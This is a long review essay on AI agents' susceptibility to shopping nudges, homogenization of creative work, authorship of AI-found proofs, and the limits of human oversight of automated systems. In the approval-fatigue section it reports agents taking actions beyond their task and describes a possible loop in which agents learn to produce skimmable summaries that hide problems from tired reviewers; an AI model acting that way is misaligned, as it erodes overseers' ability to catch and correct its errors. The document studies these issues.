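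Some people now let an AI agent shop for them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether tricks that work on tired or distracted humans also influence such agents. They used 3,600 agents running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent had to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as coffee and pasta, for a meal with friends. For a third of the agents, the simulated shop had already selected one product in each pair. For another third, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers balanced which product got the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the nudged product half the time.

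Agents chose the target product about half the time without a nudge, about 90 percent of the time when it was preselected, and about 97 percent of the time when it was labelled. The default multiplied the odds of choosing it by 8.7 and the label multiplied them by 37, but each nudge only roughly doubled the product's sales. Both nudges worked on every model, and they influenced the agents more than they had influenced people in the human experiment that Halimeh and colleagues copied.

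Letting the models reason for longer reduced the default's effect from 92 to 86 percent but raised the label's effect from 96 to 98 percent. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took the default 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91 percent of the time without reasoning and 99 percent with it.

However, other customers' satisfaction is relevant when choosing between two kinds of pasta, so a sensible human assistant would probably use the label too. The agents were also instructed to choose the product they themselves preferred, with no mention of what the user liked, so the nudge had no user preference to override. A better test would be to tell the agent to buy the cheapest coffee, then see whether a default could make it buy an expensive one.

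If agents fail that test, their users will lose control over which groceries they buy without seeing the page that steered the choice, which a shopper who accepts a bad default has at least seen. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that agents check important purchases against the user's stated criteria before paying, and that shops mark their defaults and labels in a form that agents can recognize. The first idea seems more promising, since a shop that profits from a nudge has little reason to help agents resist it.

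### Does steering take away autonomy?

Yeung objects that many nudges bypass a person's reasoning. A customer who takes the salad because it was in front has not weighed health against taste, and the manager has exploited her inattention. Yeung considers this deceptive and disrespectful, even if the salad is good for her. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such methods "work best in the dark". Algorithms make the problem worse because companies keep them secret.

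Defenders of nudging reply that every presentation of options influences choice. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front, a search engine has to put some page first, and a pension plan needs a rule for people who never fill in the form. Influence alone therefore can't make a nudge wrong, but that doesn't make every way of influencing people acceptable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites a finding that patients agree to a treatment far more often when doctors state its survival rate instead of its death rate. A doctor has to describe the treatment somehow, but that doesn't entitle her to pick the wording that will earn her a larger fee. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal for AI assistants, accordingly judges a nudge by how it works and whether people can see which way it pushes them.

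Avoiding a nudge also takes effort. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) points out that people with a default pension must spend time on the form to regain their full choice. That is little effort for one important decision, but it adds up for someone who has to check the settings of every app and website they use.

Openness may protect people less than Yeung's argument suggests. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, nudges work whether or not people know about them. Their effect depends instead on whether people already wanted the option. If so, Bovens was wrong about many nudges, and an honest designer loses little by disclosing them. But disclosure won't stop a nudge from working, as the case of the warned writers shows. It is more reassuring that the effect depends on what people already wanted. Many employees who stay in a pension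 plan presumably meant to save and hadn't got round to it. By John Christman's test, their choice is still their own if they wouldn't mind learning how they came to make it.

Consent is harder to get online. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the emotional content of almost 700,000 users' feeds to see whether their own posts would change. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect was tiny, but many people were still outraged. Facebook said users had agreed to the experiment by accepting its terms of service, but Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year.

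Dung gives a reason to think the outrage was fair. A nudge that barely works has smaller benefits, but any objection to its secrecy is just as strong, so weak nudges can be harder to justify than strong ones. This argument is about whether a company or government treats people properly, though. How much control people lose depends heavily on the size of the effect. A nudge that changes one decision in a hundred leaves nearly everyone doing what they would have done anyway.

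Personalized steering can serve people better than a single nudge for everyone. Mills points out that a uniform nudge helps some people and harms others, such as a worker who is enrolled in a plan by default when she urgently needs the money to pay off a debt. A personalized default could leave her out. But personalized steering would be harder for outsiders to criticize. Any customer can complain about a cafeteria counter because everyone sees the same one, whereas only one person sees a particular feed, and it may be different an hour later.

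A hypernudge can also be adjusted and repeated after someone ignores it. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge must be easy to avoid, and one recommended video is easy to ignore, but the app then uses the refusal to select another. Google Maps similarly gives a new route to a driver who misses a turn. He is usually grateful, because he chose the destination and will know whether he has reached it. The viewer of a feed built to maximize watching time did not choose that goal, and to tell how much the feed changed his evening, he would have to know how he would have spent it otherwise.

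## Does AI make creative work more alike?

A writing assistant can shift one person's opinions by suggesting sentences, and when millions of people take suggestions from the same few language models, their work may also become more alike. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in the variety of what many people produce or choose. It can happen even while every individual piece improves. If a school's essays got better marks than last year's but most of them now made the same argument, no one could tell from the marks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that research measuring only quality misses this loss of variety.

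### Why language models favour the typical

Suppose someone asks a model for a metaphor about time. After "Time is a", the model gives "river" a probability of 60 percent, "thief" 30 percent and "weaver" 10 percent. If the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, it will choose "river" 60 percent of the time. If people choose the three words in the same proportions, its answers will be as varied as theirs.

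Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes each probability *p*ᵢ to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the possible words. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "river" rises to 78 percent and "weaver" falls to 2 percent. Near zero, the program picks "river" every time. Many programs also discard unlikely words altogether. One common rule keeps only the likeliest words that together reach 90 percent, which here would eliminate the weaver.

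A temperature of 2 would cut "river" to 47 percent and raise "weaver" to 19 percent, but it would also make nonsensical words more likely. A 500-word story has a 5 percent chance of containing a nonsensical word if one word in 10,000 is nonsense, and a 99 percent chance if one in 100 is. When Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made chatbots more random to get more varied answers, they got nonsensical sentences, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026).

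Training on human ratings can narrow the answers further. A model that maximized its average rating would always give the answer raters liked best, even if they barely preferred it to the runner-up. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its rating, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If the factor for "river" is three times as large as for the other two answers, its share rises from 60 to 82 percent.

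Recommendations can become uniform for a similar reason. Suppose 30 percent of customers like mint ice cream best, and no other flavour has as many fans. An assistant that knows nothing about a customer has the best chance of pleasing her by suggesting mint, so it suggests mint to everybody. Salon (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT recommended a Baskin-Robbins flavour to each of 100 imaginary customers and chose one of the two most popular flavours 96 times.

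### Is the likeliest answer the average one?

The most likely next word differs from an average of the possible words, and a program doesn't have to pick the likeliest one. For example, the likeliest metaphor for time is a river, which isn't an average of a river, a thief and a weaver. Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, oversimplified when she told CBS News in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026) that language models predict the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average".

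The probabilities also depend on the prompt. A model given a baker's diary may well compare time to rising dough. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, excluding answers too unclear to classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewordings mainly made the most common idea less frequent rather than adding new ones.

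Developers could also train models for variety. Raters usually judge answers individually, so they have no reason to penalize an answer for repeating an idea that appears in many others. They could instead judge sets of answers and reward the sets that contain more ideas. The default matters because many people will type a plain request and use whatever comes back, much as many workers keep the default option in a pension plan.

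### How to measure variety

To compare texts, researchers often use a program that turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For two texts with lists *a* and *b*, the usual measure of similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The average over all pairs shows how alike a collection is. However, two texts can get a high score because they share a topic or a style, even if they express different ideas.

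Another approach is to sort the texts by their main idea and calculate the effective number of ideas,

*N* = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of writers who used idea *i*. The sum Σ*p*ᵢ² is the chance that two writers picked at random had the same idea. With ten equally common ideas, this chance is 10 percent and *N* is 10.

Now suppose half of the writers take the same AI suggestion, which is one of the ten ideas, while the rest still spread evenly over all ten. The suggested idea now has 55 percent of the writers and each of the others has 5 percent, so

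*N* = 1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.325 ≈ 3.1

Writers still use all ten ideas, but the chance that two writers have the same one has more than tripled. If the AI had suggested five of the ten ideas equally often, *N* would have fallen only to 8. Most of the fall in *N* therefore comes from the AI giving everyone the same suggestion.

Some researchers calculate the effective number from entropy, which gives rare ideas more weight. That method would give 5.3 for the same writers, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

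### Better stories, but more similar ones

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the best-known early experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model first. Other people rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unaided ones, so readers as a group got less variety even though each writer had a good reason to use the AI.

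How much variety people lose may depend on when they bring in the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites Chen and Chan's study of advertising copy. Similarity between advertisements rose by 60 percent when people had AI write them, and by 32 percent when people used AI to review them, perhaps because people who write the first draft themselves start from their own ideas.

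*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI-assisted work was more alike, with a small average effect (*d* = 0.33). If similarity follows a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece would be more similar to others in its group than about 63 percent of unaided pieces are to others in theirs. Publication bias does not explain this effect, though it may explain most of the average effect of nudges.

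The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. Dolan explains that some of the studies compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These studies also found a small loss of variety, but other changes in those years may have contributed to it. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike even after they stop using AI. Most of the evidence concerns text, so the effect on other media, such as music, is still unclear.

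### Do different models give the same answers?

Using different models could keep people's work varied only if the models produced different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports that they produce the same ones. In its most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. The figure was 90.2 percent for the 43 older models whose answers Jiang and colleagues shared, and only 3.3 percent of those answers mentioned weaving. So one metaphor dominated, and the many others were rare. Among the newer models' answers that gave just one metaphor, 85 percent used the river, so the effective number of metaphors, 1/Σ*p*², was at most 1/0.85², or about 1.4.

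Time was an unusually favourable example because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics. Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the similarity threshold used by Jiang and colleagues, who treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence mainly because answers to unrelated prompts score only about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these differing pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured. So the models did converge, but less than the original comparison suggested.

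A bigger gap in the evidence is that Jiang and colleagues never asked people for metaphors. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps 80 percent of them would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Dolan describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. Individual chatbots scored about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. Because it compares chatbots with people, this study is better evidence of convergence than the metaphors. However, a user who asks for something unusual may get more varied answers than the standard tests did.

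### When an AI agent chooses for someone

Someone who lets an AI choose what to read or watch could end up with tastes more like everyone else's, or with a narrower range of tastes. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *The Basic B**** Effect*.

They first had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages that each of 1,000 American Facebook users already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized one had a short profile. Both agents chose more popular pages than random picks from the same pairs would have, but the effects were small (*d* = 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one). This comparison doesn't show whether the agents differed from people, who might also have chosen the more popular page.

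The second study compared the agents' choices with those of 348 people, who each picked at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from catalogues of 150 each. For each person, a generic agent and an agent with a profile based on that person's ChatGPT history then each made the same number of choices.

| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | Much less unusual (*d* = 2.20) | More unusual (0.74) |
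| Spread over categories | Wider (0.29) | About the same |
| Difference between the chosen items | Larger (0.29) | Smaller (0.18) |

In this study, each agent reduced one kind of variety and increased another, although the paper's title mentions only the losses. The generic agent gave people a wider range than they chose for themselves, and the personalized agent picked less popular items than they did.

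Most of the personalized agents did not reflect how adventurous each person was, which is a more worrying result for human control. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices. Agents that could see what a person had actually chosen did better on this, but they also chose from a narrower range. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much an agent explores. In real life people can also reject a dull list or ask for something stranger, which the experiment did not allow.

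### Who is the author?

How original a work is doesn't determine how much control its creator has over it. Thousands of poets have produced similar work by freely choosing to write sonnets about love, and people can lose control of work that is highly original. Someone who types "write me a story" and prints the result controls very little of it, while someone who rejects a dozen drafts and rewrites the ending controls much more.

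In 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he had not written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) replies that the author is the person who can answer for a text, even if some of the work happened outside that person's head. For Bjerre, the important question is whether people can still understand, judge and redirect the work.

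Bjerre is right that using a tool doesn't cancel authorship, but being able to answer for a text isn't enough to make someone its author. A president answers for a speech an aide wrote, and may understand every word of it, but the aide is still its writer. Thorborg's claim to have written the book depends on which parts he decided, and readers can't tell this from the finished text.

As AI takes over more of the process, the stage at which a person steps in also matters. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most studies of homogenization put a person in charge and let AI make suggestions, whereas AI systems can now carry out much of a writing project on their own. A person who invents the plot at the start has a different kind of control from one who picks the best of ten finished stories. The person picking can reject bad work but can't choose a story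 that isn't among the ten.

### What mathematicians fear losing

Mathematics is a clear example of these questions because AI can now produce proofs, the field's central product, with little human help. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The medal winners accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that the race to solve them as a benchmark is harming the subject.

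The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without finding a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of new understanding. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument and teaching it, until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding. If companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems could rise while human understanding hardly improves. The declaration also says that rushed announcements often fail to cite earlier work properly, and that students have traditionally developed their skills on such problems.

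Some mathematicians disagree. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal is to add to public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discovery.

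Juhász is right that an AI-written proof gives people something new to study, and a wrong or missing proof would teach them less. But his argument doesn't refute the medallists' claim about time and incentives. Explaining a proof can take years and may bring less fame than finding it. If AI companies take most of the fame for finding proofs, mathematics may attract fewer of the people who would have explained them. A few months of experience can't show whether this prediction is true. The declaration itself accepts that AI could speed up real understanding, and says the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

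### Credit for a proof

Readers use authorship to see who deserves credit for a work and who is responsible for it. These are usually the same people, but with AI they can be different. A technical paper on a famous geometry question, the Erdős unit distance problem, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed and that singling out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof would be unfair. Most publishers don't accept an AI tool as an author, reasoning that it can't take responsibility for the work.

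The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, affirms "the humanity of authorship". Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political position, not as a consequence of what the word "author" means. It responds to mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI system could sometimes deserve authorship of a valid proof.

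The dispute now concerns a sizable share of work. In August, 25 percent of math preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4 percent in April 2026, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

A single list of names can't fully satisfy either side. If a mathematician signs a proof that a model found unaided, someone can answer questions about it, but readers will give that person too much credit. If only the model is listed, the credit may be accurate, but nobody has accepted responsibility. A paper could avoid both problems by stating separately who or what found the argument, who checked it and who will answer for it. Computers can check many proofs, so responsibility for correctness may matter less in mathematics than in journalism. Credit still matters a great deal because universities consider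 it when hiring.

### Can more people create?

Defenders of AI can argue that it helps people create things they otherwise wouldn't have. Someone with a good story but weak written English can now finish it, and in Doshi and Hauser's study, the less creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. Measures of variety can miss this benefit. Suppose 1,000 writers are spread evenly over ten ideas, and AI then lets another 1,000 people write. If 900 of the newcomers all choose the same old idea and the other 100 each choose a different new one, the number of ideas rises from 10 to 110. But the effective number of ideas falls from 10 to about 3.7, because half of all the writers now share one idea. Readers who can find the 100 new stories are better off, though a feed that ranks stories by popularity may make those stories hard to find.

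In August 2026, a few undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 student teams would use AI to attack open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic agreed to give $1 million in computing credits and OpenAI promised to match it. About 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. A letter against the event drew signatures from about 2,000 mathematicians, who feared it would produce a lot of poor work and let AI companies take credit for the students' efforts.

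The two groups eventually agreed on a different goal. The students would use AI to look for new proofs of old results, including one whose existing proof runs to more than 250 pages. Some teams would then spend two months improving their write-ups with mentors. This meant using AI to pursue mathematical understanding, which the Fields medallists feared people would neglect.

The Mathathon is weak evidence that AI will open mathematics to everyone, because the students were hardly outsiders. They also depended on sponsors for computing power. OpenAI withdrew while the two groups were starting to talk, and Anthropic and the organizers later agreed to part ways. The event went ahead with support from a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Terence Tao, but few amateurs could expect such help if a company withdrew the tools they relied on.

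## Can people keep control in work that relies on machine predictions?

Many organizations try to keep control of automated work by having a human in the loop, a person who reviews, approves or can override the machine's output. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this person is often badly prepared for the job. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but AI researchers still cite her paper.

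Once a computer runs a chemical plant, the operator's remaining tasks are to watch for failures and take over when one happens. An operator who controls the plant by hand every day can bring it to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments. After years of watching a computer do this, she may overshoot and overcorrect, making the temperature swing back and forth. She also knows less about the plant's current state when she takes over. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. When she has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

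Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this because, as Bainbridge points out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

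The more reliable the machine, then, the less prepared its supervisor is to step in when it fails, because she has had less practice. If it fails only once in ten years, she gets no practice at all. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She also feared that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. This doesn't mean that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall, since one failure in ten years may be an excellent record even if the operator handles it badly.

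### What European law expects of the overseer

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that judge loan applications. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

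The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, institutions that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

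Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't stop an employer from giving each reviewer 200 cases a day. The warning may also do little, as happened when researchers told writers that their autocomplete tool was biased.

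Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people can't do what the policies expect. In his view, these rules make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the software harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting it.

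Human oversight sometimes works. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by the software that helps them screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A reviewer may also know something that isn't in the file, and removing her wouldn't make a bad algorithm fairer. An agency could keep its reviewers while being required to prove that they catch mistakes. Green's objection is strongest against rules that require human review without requiring evidence that it works. Article 14 is open to this criticism because it requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

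### When does a human check reduce errors?

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide claims, and a clerk reviews every decision. The software errs at rate *e*. The clerk corrects a share *d* of its errors, but she also spoils a share *w* of its correct decisions by changing them. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

where the first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she introduces.

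Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the software's errors but changes 3 percent of its correct decisions to wrong ones. If the software gets 200 out of 1,000 claims wrong, she fixes 80 and adds 24 new errors, which leaves 144. If it gets only 50 wrong, she fixes 20 but adds 28 or 29, so her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 or 59.

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review |
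|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 3.57% |

The check stops paying when the errors she fixes equal the errors she adds, which happens when

*e* = *w* / (*w* + *d*) = 0.03 / 0.43 ≈ 7%

Better software can make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she works as well as before. If Bainbridge is right, she will work less well, because she will stop expecting errors once they are rare. If she caught only 20 percent of errors, the break-even point would rise to 13 percent.

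These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If the software gets 1 percent of claims wrong, the clerk fixes four errors in 1,000 claims and introduces about 30. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done more than about seven times as much harm as each one she makes. That might be true if the software's errors leave families without money and hers result in a few people being paid for an extra week.

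The clerk would also do better if she reviewed only disputed decisions. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. Of the people affected by those errors, 25 appeal, and so do 50 people whose claims were decided correctly. A third of the disputed decisions are then wrong, far above the break-even point, so she fixes ten errors and introduces one or two. This is a good argument for a right to human review on request, as long as people know that the office has made a decision about them and why. Many of the Dutch parents did not have that information.

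### Do people and AI do better together?

In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did much better on the measured outcomes than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*), but slightly worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

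The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat them both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
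| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging when the AI is wrong.

In the review, combining people and machines reduced performance when people had to choose between fixed options. It seemed to improve performance when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

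In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger review covering only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The review includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers themselves at each stage. But the two reviews have few studies in common, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem persists.

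A conversation with an AI may work better than a single piece of advice from it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 39 percent. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people alone.

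Copying can't explain this, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. With GPT-4o, people went from a wrong answer to a right one on an average of 29 percent of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6 percent. With the small model, the averages were 25 and 12.3 percent. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people got advice and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, however, people with the AI's advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong.

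The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so dialogue may not be the only reason their results differed. Both language models are old, and a person can add less to a model that already gets nearly everything right. Still, the study gives some hope that people can learn to work well with AI. Those who gained most tended to be good at inferring what information the AI had, a skill that made no difference to how well they worked alone, and they were not always the best at working alone.

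### Approval fatigue

Besides giving answers, an AI agent carries out steps such as searching a folder, editing files and sending an email, and many agents ask the user's permission before steps that could do damage. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement wears out the person who is supposed to provide control. Their argument updates Bainbridge's, though they describe a user who has too much to do rather than an operator who has too little.

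Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent makes the user worse at supervising it. She has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct, safe and necessary while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces plans and records of its reasoning faster than she can read them. After enough requests for approval, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which researchers call approval fatigue. She also loses situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening and what it means, so she can't easily step in when something goes wrong. As she practises the underlying work less, she gets worse at judging it.

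They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, they may train it to get approvals. A tired user more readily approves a confident, easy-to-skim summary than a detailed one that reveals a problem. The agent would then produce more of the summaries that make careful review difficult, without anyone intending it.

People were approving things without reading them long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few users pay attention to permission screens when they install an app. Agents make informed approval harder because a step can look harmless and still complete a harmful sequence. Attaching a file to an email is normal, but a user might refuse if she remembered that the agent had copied salary records into that file ten steps earlier.

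Several recent studies suggest that approval fatigue is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The reports of mishandled files can't show how often approval requests prevent harm, because people don't report cases where a user refused a request and nothing went wrong.

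Letting users write their own rules for an AI agent does not necessarily give them more control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided in advance which kinds of action an agent could take freely and which needed their approval. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. People with their own rules blocked less overreach than people using an ordinary human-in-the-loop design.

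Experienced users of AI agents may be adapting sensibly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that these users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often. Similarly, a driving instructor stops commenting on every turn but keeps a foot near the brake. This works only if users notice problems in time, which frequent interruptions don't prove.

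Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and some of their evidence for lasting damage is weak. For example, they cite the essay-writing study with brain recordings, which showed lower effort but not a loss of ability. The evidence that people stop reading approval requests is much stronger than the evidence that people harm their ability to think by supervising agents.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

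People might rely less on a machine's answer if they formed their own view before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt people who would otherwise accept an answer without thinking.

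When the AI was wrong, 64 percent of the choices made with immediate advice matched its mistake and 8 percent were right. With the forcing designs, 48 percent matched the mistake and 27 percent were right. People with no AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with immediate advice.

Yet they did not make people significantly more accurate overall. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Forcing raised *d* in the error formula, the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, from 8 to 27 percent. But the overall scores imply that *w*, the share of the AI's correct answers that people spoiled, also rose, from roughly 28 to 33 percent, which offset most of the gain. Anyone who always copied the AI would have been right 75 percent of the time.

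The forcing designs also annoyed some users, and people rated them as more complex than immediate advice. Those who enjoy thinking hard got most of the benefit, but they also liked the designs less. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a forced wait. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

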